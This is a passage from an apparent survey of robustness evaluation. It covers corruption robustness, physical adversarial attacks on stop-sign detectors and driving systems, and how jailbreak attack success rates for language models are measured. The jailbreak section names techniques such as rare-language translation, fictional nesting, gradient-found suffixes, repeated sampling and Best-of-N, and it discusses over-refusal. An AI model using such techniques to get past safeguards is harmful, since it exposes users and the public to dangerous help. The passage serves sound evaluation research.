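Models that handle corruptions better still don't always handle natural shifts better. DINOv2 handles corruptions better than SigLIP 2 but does worse on every set of real photographs, by 12 points on ObjectNet. Progress has also been uneven. DINOv3 loses 7.0 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 and PEcore loses 7.7, about as much as EfficientNet-L2 lost in 2020.

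Corruptions can still help decide which photographs to test in the real world. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, studied 44 classifiers on photographs that others had displayed on a screen or printed and then photographed again. For each image that a classifier got right, they made 18 corrupted copies and averaged the probability the classifier gave the true class. They checked how many failures on re-photographed images came from the fifth of the images with the lowest averages.

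Under mild conditions, this fifth of the images contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. The fifth on which the classifier was initially least confident contained 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would contain 20%. Under the most extreme print conditions, however, the corrupted copies predicted failures hardly better than chance. A developer could use this method to run fewer physical tests, but would still need some.

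Accuracy and robustness may be less closely related in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that these models' robustness to corruptions does not depend simply on size. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions on which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. If that holds generally, a trend line based on accuracy will predict little about these models' robustness, and effective robustness will be less useful for comparing them.

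### Are attacks and corruptions one problem?

Ford and colleagues argue that we should expect adversarial examples from a model that makes errors in random noise. They start from the same flat-boundary geometry as randomized smoothing. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value pushes a CIFAR-10 image across a flat boundary 1% of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 from the image, less than a twentieth of the noise's typical length of 5.5.

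On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the nearest errors that Ford and colleagues could find were roughly where they would be if the networks' boundaries were flat, although real boundaries are not. They also use a theorem showing that if any model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within 0.23 of an error. To raise that distance to 0.5, the error rate in noise would have to fall to about three in ten million. The theorem applies to distances from the noisy copies, but an attacker usually starts from the clean image.

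Researchers can use this argument as an easy check on new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that only masked gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a defence is said to resist small attacks but does no better in noise, the claim deserves suspicion. The check can be wrong, because an adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small attacks without improving in noise.

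The link is much weaker for other corruptions. The next table compares the accuracy of Inception-v3 on ImageNet photographs after ordinary training and after training on noisy images, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

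Adversarial training showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. It helped with noise and blur, but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe contrast change. Ford and colleagues report these failures and therefore recommend testing defences on a broad set of corruptions. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) adds that ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions leave out common changes such as occlusions, shifts and rotations.

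Later work also finds that robustness to corruptions and robustness to adversarial attacks can vary separately. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) forced vision transformers to represent their internal features in fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions decreased, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and accuracy on clean images fell with it. Robustness to attacks was low throughout, even in the networks that handled corruptions best. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that training on adversarial perturbations can improve robustness to distribution shift in some circumstances, although earlier work had described a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift.

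The evidence links robustness to corruption with robustness to adversarial attack, but does not show that they are one problem. If a classifier makes errors on images with Gaussian noise, small adversarial changes will probably cause errors too. However, good accuracy on corrupted images is not evidence of safety against attackers, and a defence against attackers can make a classifier less accurate on foggy images.

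## Traffic signs: measuring the effect on the whole driving system

A traffic sign detector is one component of a driving system. It looks for signs in each camera frame, a tracker links the detections across frames, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker would be more likely to knock a stop sign over than to alter it. Even if someone alters the sign and the detector misses it in many frames, the car may still stop.

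A component-level test evaluates the detector alone, while a system-level test evaluates what the car does. *AD²* (2026) also distinguishes open-loop tests, which run the software on recorded drives, from closed-loop tests, in which each decision affects what happens next.

### Stop signs in a simulator

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published attacks that put a printed pattern on a stop sign so that detectors miss it. Earlier researchers had counted the frames in which the detector failed. Wang and colleagues counted how often the car broke the traffic rule:

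violation rate = runs in which the car passes the stop line / all runs

They printed the altered signs, filmed them from a road at distances between 45 and 4 metres, and ran four detectors on the videos to measure detection rates in nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output so that the detection rate matched the one measured for that distance. A tracker, a planner and controllers, some of them taken from real driving software, reacted to the remaining detections. Each test consisted of ten runs at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

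The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the attack and the detector. But none made the car run the sign at speeds where it reliably stopped for an ordinary one. In one case, the car was travelling at 30 miles per hour and needed about 15 metres to brake. The detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 20 and 15 metres away, so the system was tracking it early enough for the car to stop.

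The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. YOLOv2, the detector in that test, could not detect even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, and every miss at those distances counted as a success for the attack. With the same averaging, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign in 66% of frames.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances where a detection can affect whether the car stops. The table compares the original attacks with a partial and a full redesign.

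| Detector and speed | Attack | Frames missed, all distances | Frames missed, critical distances | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | Partial redesign | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% |
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | Full redesign | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | Original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | Full redesign | 62.3% | 57.4% | 100% |

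Against YOLOv2, the partial redesign raised the usual component score by only three points but raised the violation rate from 0% to 90%. Across all the tests, the full redesign brought the average violation rate to about 70%.

The reassuring result for the original attacks also depends on how hard the car can brake. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, the original attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in up to half of the runs at 35 miles per hour. With braking of 6 metres per second squared, it never succeeded. Attacks on pedestrian detection were more effective than those on stop signs. An existing attack that uses a pattern printed on a T-shirt led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs on average, and its redesigned version in 82%.

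### From missed frames to a missed sign

The trackers in these tests accepted an object after three or four detections in a row and dropped it after 5 to 40 misses in a row, so a few missed frames often change nothing. Which frames matter depends on braking distance. A detector that misses a sign at 45 metres can still find it in time, but a first detection at 5 metres is too late for the car to brake.

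In an invented example, a camera records 50 frames of a stop sign before the car has to brake. The detector misses the sign in 90% of frames, but a single detection is enough to make the car stop. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all 50 frames and the car fails to stop is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

But misses are rarely independent, because neighbouring frames are similar. In each row of the next table, the detector misses the sign in 90% of frames.

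| How the misses occur | Chance of missing the sign altogether |
|---|---|
| Independently, in 90% of frames on every approach | 0.5% |
| In every frame on half of the approaches, and independently in 80% of frames on the rest | 50% |
| In every frame on nine approaches out of ten, and never on the tenth | 90% |

The rule for accepting a sign can matter as much. If the tracker requires four detections in a row, the car fails to register the sign on more than 99% of approaches, even when misses are independent. Wang and colleagues deleted detections at random, frame by frame, so their violation rates may be too low for attacks that cause long runs of misses.

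A second sensor, like a second frame, helps less when both tend to fail together. If a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000. Heavy rain that blinds both sensors removes most of this benefit. Wang and colleagues expect checking the camera against lidar to make attacks harder, but do not consider it a fundamental defence.

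Other parts of the software can also override a misled model. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs in CARLA, a public simulator. When the model's planned path points too far from the next GPS point on the route, two of the programs steer towards that point instead. To steer the car off course, an attack therefore had to get past this rule as well as fool the model. Attacks that made the car stop for no reason needed less tailoring and often worked on several programs.

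A human driver can correct some errors too, if there is time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which patches on the road made a lane-centring system leave its lane before the driver could react. The rest of the system can also make an error worse. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites evidence that small perception errors can cause disproportionately large control failures in a closed loop.

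### Four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models to find out whether such attacks work on cars in general. They do not say which four, but chose them from the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Two of the four recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one recognising both.

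The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared three published attacks using public detectors and drove each car past the altered signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. This criterion is closer to measuring harm than counting the frames in which a detector misses the sign, though a driver who sees the sign on the road can still obey it.

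Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, and both were among the six attacks on one car's stop sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where researchers had transferred the attacks between academic models. The low average understates how vulnerable that one car was. One of the two successful attacks had worked less than 20% of the time in its original tests.

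Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the cars' memory of signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work throughout the approach, while an attack that makes the car display a nonexistent sign only has to work once, briefly.

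They propose two new measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a false sign appear. Both divide the approach into *n* distance ranges and use the attack's success rate per frame in each range, *f*ᵢ:

SysHA = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*m*/*n*)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*m*/*n*)

Here *m* is the number of chances the car has to memorise a sign. It equals *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which detection becomes possible, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the time it takes to memorise a sign. Suppose an attack always fails in one of two ranges and always works in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but SysHA is 0% and SysAA is 100%.

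Three published hiding attacks whose designers had full access to the detector succeeded in an average of 57%, 87% and 48% of frames, but their SysHA was 7%, 45% and 5%. The new measures can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. One earlier paper's hiding attack fooled the detector in about three times as many frames as its false-sign attack, but the hiding attack's SysHA was 45% and the false-sign attack's SysAA was 88%.

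These scores depend heavily on *t*, the time a car needs to memorise a sign. The researchers know only that *t* is at most one second in the cars with memory. If an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames at every distance, and the car approaches from 30 metres at 30 miles per hour, SysHA is 79% when *t* is one second and 0.9% when it is a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues average over this whole range. The formulas also multiply probabilities as if success at one moment were independent of success at the next, so they understate the effect of hiding attacks whose successes cluster.

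Memory also cannot explain every failed attack on real cars. The car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, while the car that two attacks fooled had it. Some attacks probably did not transfer to the companies' detectors. The low speed also helped the cars, because at 5 miles per hour a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with under four seconds at 30.

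### Weighting errors by their consequences

Researchers can also keep testing components but count only the errors that would matter on the road. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who wants cars to brake suddenly so that the vehicles behind hit them. It helps this attacker if a car misreads a 120 km/h sign as a stop sign or as a limit of 60 km/h or less, but not if the car misreads it as 100 km/h. Group-based robustness against this attacker is the share of inputs from the chosen source classes that the attacker cannot make the model misclassify as any of the harmful target classes.

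Suppose two models are tested on 100 speed limit signs. Attacks can make model A misread 50 of the signs, but can make it mistake only 5 for signs in a harmful class. They can make model B misread 30, and can make it mistake all 30 for signs in a harmful class. B has higher robust accuracy (70% against 50%), but A has higher group-based robustness (95% against 70%). To measure group-based robustness, testers have to aim their attacks at the harmful classes, because an attack that stops at any error may stop at a harmless one.

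Lin and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of several sign classifiers, changing only the random starting weights. Group-based robustness correlated weakly with ordinary accuracy and with the usual robustness scores (between −0.4 and 0.4). Copies of one design differ little on the usual scores, so a weak correlation is partly to be expected. Lin and colleagues also adapted adversarial training to the attacker's goal. In a face-recognition task, this raised group-based robustness to as much as 3.5 times that of an existing defence, with similar ordinary accuracy.

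Group-based robustness ignores where the car is and how fast it is moving. Planner-centred metrics take this into account by measuring how detection errors change the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on recorded traffic to predict where a car will go next. They run it once with the true objects around the car and once with the detected ones. Their score, PKL, adds up the differences between the two predictions over the next few seconds:

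PKL = Σ D(*p*(position | true objects) ‖ *p*(position | detected objects))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In a simplified case with two options, the true scene gives a 90% chance of driving on and a 10% chance of braking. If the detector reports a car ahead that isn't there and the chances reverse, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car off to the side and the chances become 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002. In cases where PKL and a standard detection score ranked the danger of errors differently, 79% of people's answers matched PKL's ranking.

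Li and Yang (2023) object in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that a large change of plan is not always harmful. A car may make a long, safe detour around a traffic cone that is not there, or swerve slightly and hit a real one. Their metric, TIP, uses the planner's own costs. In one of their examples, hitting a cone has a cost of 10 and a hard stop has a cost of 5. The cone is actually at the side of the road, so driving on is better by 5. If the detector places it in the car's path, stopping appears better by 5, so the error has shifted the comparison by 10. TIP reports the largest such shift when the best action is compared with the alternatives.

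TIP and PKL can rank the same errors differently. For a car that needs about 30 metres to stop, PKL rates a missed obstacle as worse the closer it is. TIP gives the worst score to one missed at 30 metres, because the car would hit an obstacle at 20 metres even if it detected it. Braking from 20 metres would still soften the impact, so TIP's ranking makes sense only if a slow collision is nearly as bad as a fast one. When the two metrics disagreed about real scenes, ten human drivers sided with TIP 61% of the time. Li and Yang warn that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner.

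Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, avoid the need for a planner by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. For a missed stationary object, the required braking is

*a* = *v*² / (2 × (*R* − *v* × *t*))

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* is the distance to the object and *t* is the reaction time. At 15 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a missed car 50 metres ahead requires braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, and one 20 metres ahead requires 7.3. For phantom objects, they instead estimate how much speed the car would lose by braking for nothing. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They recommend the metrics for finding errors worth studying, not as a replacement for closed-loop tests.

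### What whole-system tests cost

Wang and colleagues (2024) needed over two hours per car to run each test three times, and estimated that 30 repetitions would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. Three runs are too few to measure an attack's success rate precisely. An attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

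Road tests of ordinary driving need far more data. Philion and colleagues point out that failures are rare, no two drives are the same, and simulators give biased estimates of performance on real roads. Results are also hard to compare because research teams often build their own vehicle, software and test course. Wong and colleagues therefore propose a public leaderboard for attacks and defences in CARLA. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a shared platform that runs the same kinds of attack in simulation and on physical vehicles. Public records can still be lost, as when the existing CARLA leaderboard moved to a new host in 2025 and its historical results disappeared.

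Open-loop tests take less effort to run than closed-loop tests and can sometimes predict their results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a recent open-loop score and closed-loop driving, across only eight driving methods. *iPad* (2025) compared versions of one driving model saved during training and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in a closed loop. One likely reason is that the other cars in a recording cannot react to what the model does. Both papers studied ordinary driving, so neither shows whether open-loop scores predict behaviour under attack.

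Component tests also remain useful for explaining why a system passed. A violation rate of 0% does not show whether the detector, the tracker or the brakes prevented the violation, or how close the car came to running the sign. Detector measurements also stay valid when other parts change. Wang and colleagues (2023) filmed their signs once, then used the same detection rates to test several trackers and braking limits in simulation.

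## Attack success rates for language models

Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past this training and any filters around it. Researchers have no agreed norm ball for text, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while translating it changes every word but keeps the meaning. Researchers therefore usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

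### The parts of a rate

Every attack success rate depends on five choices:

- The requests: researchers need a list of things the model should not help with, such as building a phishing website.
- The attack method: some attackers translate the request into a rare language or hide it in a science-fiction story. Others use gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply.
- The number of attempts: models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time.
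- The judge: a person or, more often, a program decides whether each response counts as a success.
- The combining rule: this turns the results of many attempts into one number.

The effect of the combining rule is easy to underestimate. In this hypothetical test, an attacker tries each of three prompt templates once on each of four requests.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
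| Request A | works | fails | fails |
| Request B | fails | works | fails |
| Request C | fails | works | fails |
| Request D | fails | fails | works |

The attacker succeeds in 4 of 12 attempts, or 33%. The best single template works on 50% of the requests, and every request (100%) has at least one template that works on it. A paper could report any of these figures as its attack success rate. The 50% matters to someone who wants to publish one jailbreak for others to use, and the 100% matters to an attacker who has a single goal and will try every template. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that two jailbreak papers use the name "Top-1" for different rules, success with the best single template in one and success with at least one template in the other.

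### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability, which a threat model has to define. Their threat model consists of a success criterion (which responses count as harmful), a goal distribution (which requests attackers make, and how often) and conditions (what attackers know and what resources they have). For a single attempt with an unaltered request, the probability is

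α = P(*s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1)

Here *P* is a request drawn from the goal distribution, *L*(*P*) is the model's response, and *s* equals 1 if the response meets the success criterion. Researchers can rarely observe *s* or the goal distribution directly, so they substitute a judge for *s* and a fixed list of requests for the distribution.

A comparison of two attack success rates has to meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, given the claim the comparison is meant to support. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own probability.

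Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first requirement with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. To call the new treatment better, doctors have to assume that the result holds for patients outside the trial and that survival matters more than side effects or cost. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, nobody would accept the conclusion, and enrolling more patients would not fix the mismatch. They argue that jailbreak papers often make similarly mismatched comparisons.

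### Asking the same thing again

A 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2, a model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, had a success rate of 31%. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, which changes the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 89%. But Greedy Coordinate Gradient got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 and kept the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

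To separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings. They also tried two higher temperatures, at which the model picks unlikely words more often. On the version with 13 billion weights, about 20% of individual responses succeeded, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

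This happens because a higher temperature spreads the chances of success more evenly over the prompts. Some prompts that nearly always worked now work less often, and some that never worked now work occasionally. The next table shows the effect with invented numbers for 100 prompts.

| | Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | At least one success in 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 100% on 20 prompts, 0% on 80 | 20% | 20% |
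| High temperature | 60% on 20 prompts, 10% on 80 | 20% | 99.5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a smaller Llama 2 model a different set of 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. By their judge's count, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best reached 88% on this model and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new jailbreak show that it works better than repeating the request without one.

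The 83% is probably too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered requests to the same model 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature. The classifier that Chouldechova's team had used as a judge counted 80% of the requests as successes. A newer language model acting as judge counted 50%, and a researcher who read the responses counted roughly 42%. Some of the other responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even 42% is a large increase, since the automated judges found no successes when the model answered each request once.

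The number of responses an attack can collect can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, another small model. DeepInception, which hides a request in nested layers of fiction, was allowed one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request was allowed up to 25 responses and succeeded on 64%. When both were limited to five responses, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

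### Requests that are not harmful

Some of the 160 requests in the repeated-asking test should not count as harmful. Their creators intended each one to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. In some categories, including adult content, models answered 80% to 94% of the requests without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues see these high rates as a sign of badly chosen requests rather than dangerous models.

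They also compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy at the time. One request clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many are only questions about whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails, and don't name a campaign. Yet the test's creators had concluded from the high success rate in this category that jailbreaks work despite OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities.

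Attack success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has made the requests in different categories equally difficult. A model may fail more often on adult content than on crime only because the crime requests are more blatant. The comparison would make sense if researchers drew both sets of requests from real use, because the rates would then measure how often the model fails on each kind of request in practice, as an operational profile does for a sign classifier.

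### Errors by the judge

The simplest judge counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrases typical of a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues compared this keyword matching with a trained classifier and a language model that follows written scoring instructions. The table gives success rates for four of their eight attacks, averaged over three small models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language model |
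|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model refines the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranks first under keyword matching and last when the language model judges success. The researchers read the 50 responses selected for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they don't help the attacker.

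Even a fairly accurate judge can make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a formula for the rate that researchers should expect to measure from single responses:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

α is the true success probability, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two models both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. The error rates below follow from their figures.

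| | TPR | FPR | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

Model B looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on its responses. If researchers measure both error rates against human labels, they can correct for this by computing (rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which gives 50% for both models. They have to measure the errors separately for each model and each attack, which jailbreak papers rarely do. The choice of judge can also change which of two models looks safer. In one published case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

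Studies disagree about how good today's judges are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of responses that people had labelled. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. Both sets are in English, and the team behind JADES created the first set.

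A judge can also get the overall rate nearly right while making many mistakes. In the second set, people had labelled 73 of 330 responses (22%) as successes. The accuracy and precision that Mu reports for the judge used in JailbreakBench imply that it counted about 85 (26%). About 30 of those were wrong, and it missed 18 real successes. The same judge could be far off on another attack where the two kinds of error do not offset each other.

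*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower accuracy. It compares four judges with human labels on attacks against four models, and finds that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, correctly judged only 45% of responses from the model where it did worst. Mu found that the same classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of the first set.

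Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of responses. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only responses that another judge had already counted as harmful, which left out most plain refusals, and those are easy to recognise. The accuracy figures also come from a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so always giving the same verdict would score 50%. The result therefore applies to hard cases, not to everything a judge sees in a typical test. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the labelled responses were harmful. It gives counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless but lists the shares as 78% and 22%. It also says that labels became rarer as harm increased, which suggests that the counts are right and the percentages are swapped.

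False positives inflate the measured success rate more when an attack makes more attempts. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its responses as harmful. If the errors are independent and a request counts as a success when any response to it is judged harmful, the measured success rate is 1% after one attempt and 63% after 100. Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request, is especially prone to this inflation. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the rate by the share of the judge's positives that are correct, so it does not account for successes that the judge missed.

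### Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge

Public contests provide success rates for current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of a contest that the security company ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) broke a model. Among the 24 ranked models, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

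Gray Swan sells this kind of testing. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and that AI companies sponsor some of its prizes. The company therefore has business ties with some of the developers whose models it ranks.

A rate of 0.3% per attempt may sound safe, but attackers can try many times. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be

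1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

At a success rate of 11.4% per attempt, an attacker would reach the same chance of success after about 12 attempts. By this calculation, an attacker needs about 40 times as many attempts against the most robust model in the contest as against the least robust one.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder than others. The average chance of success per attempt is 0.3% in each row of the next table.

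| How the chance is spread over the requests | Requests that succeed within 500 attempts each |
|---|---|
| 0.3% on every request | 78% |
| 1% on three requests in ten, 0% on the rest | 30% |
| 10% on three requests in 100, 0% on the rest | 3% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that, in attacks on leading models with 159 harmful requests, the chance of success on one attempt varied widely between requests. Many requests had a very low chance, so the average success rate rose much more slowly with more attempts than the formula for a single request would suggest.

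Attackers also differ in skill. Only 1,179 of the contest's participants, or 26%, broke any model, although the average participant made more than 1,200 attempts. If every attempt had carried a 2.8% chance of success, 94% of participants who made 100 attempts would have succeeded at least once. So either most participants made only a few attempts, or skilled participants made most of the breaks. A skilled attacker could be far more likely to succeed within 500 attempts than the formula implies, and a beginner far less likely.

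People learn from failed attempts, and once they find a jailbreak they can use it again. An average success rate of 0.3% could come from one attacker who failed 997 times, then found a jailbreak and used it three times. The rate would be higher if it were measured per conversation, because Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt. A jailbreak that takes ten messages counts as nine failures and one success.

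### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, compares each model with itself. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines the resilience gap as the difference between a model's safety score on ordinary harmful requests and its score when the same tests include jailbreaks:

resilience gap = safety score without attacks − safety score under attack

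Testers measure the model's safety with an existing benchmark, then measure it again under a standard set of jailbreaks, such as role-play, misdirection and encoded text. They use the same automated judge for both scores. In the draft version of the benchmark, the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower safety grade. For five models that also accept images, the average drop was 25.27 points.

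The gap measures how much the jailbreaks add to a model's existing failures, which the success rate under attack alone does not. But a small gap can also mean the model was unsafe to begin with, as these invented scores illustrate.

| | Without attacks | Under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 78% | 20 points |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Model C | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

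Model A has the largest gap but is the safest model in both tests. The relative corruption error for image classifiers has the same weakness, because a classifier that guesses at random looks perfectly robust. Buyers therefore need to see both scores as well as the gap.

Using one judge for both scores does not remove its errors. If the judge has the same error rates in both tests, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% therefore turns a gap of 25 points into 20. If jailbreaks produce odd text that the judge more often mistakes for harmful help, a gap can appear where none exists. For example, if the judge wrongly flags 2% of a perfectly safe model's ordinary responses and 12% of its responses to jailbreaks, the measured gap is 10 points.

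The standard set of jailbreaks makes models easier to compare, but real attackers can adapt to the model they are attacking. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences for which researchers first reported low attack success rates, so a small resilience gap against a fixed set of attacks does not show that a model would withstand a determined attacker. MLCommons also found that the most effective tactic differed widely from model to model, so attackers have good reason to try several.

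### Refusal, safety and severity

Most jailbreak research treats a model as safe if it refuses harmful requests, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0%, but it would be useless, and some of its refusals, such as refusing to give advice about dating apps, would protect nobody. A model can also refuse to write a complete plan for a crime but answer a series of innocent-looking questions, and those answers together can give the attacker the same information. A test that only counts answers to openly harmful requests would miss this.

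A response that does not refuse may still be harmless, as the translations on Vicuna show. StrongREJECT, the scoring method that Nguyen and colleagues gave to their language-model judge, therefore also rates the quality of the answer:

score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2)/8

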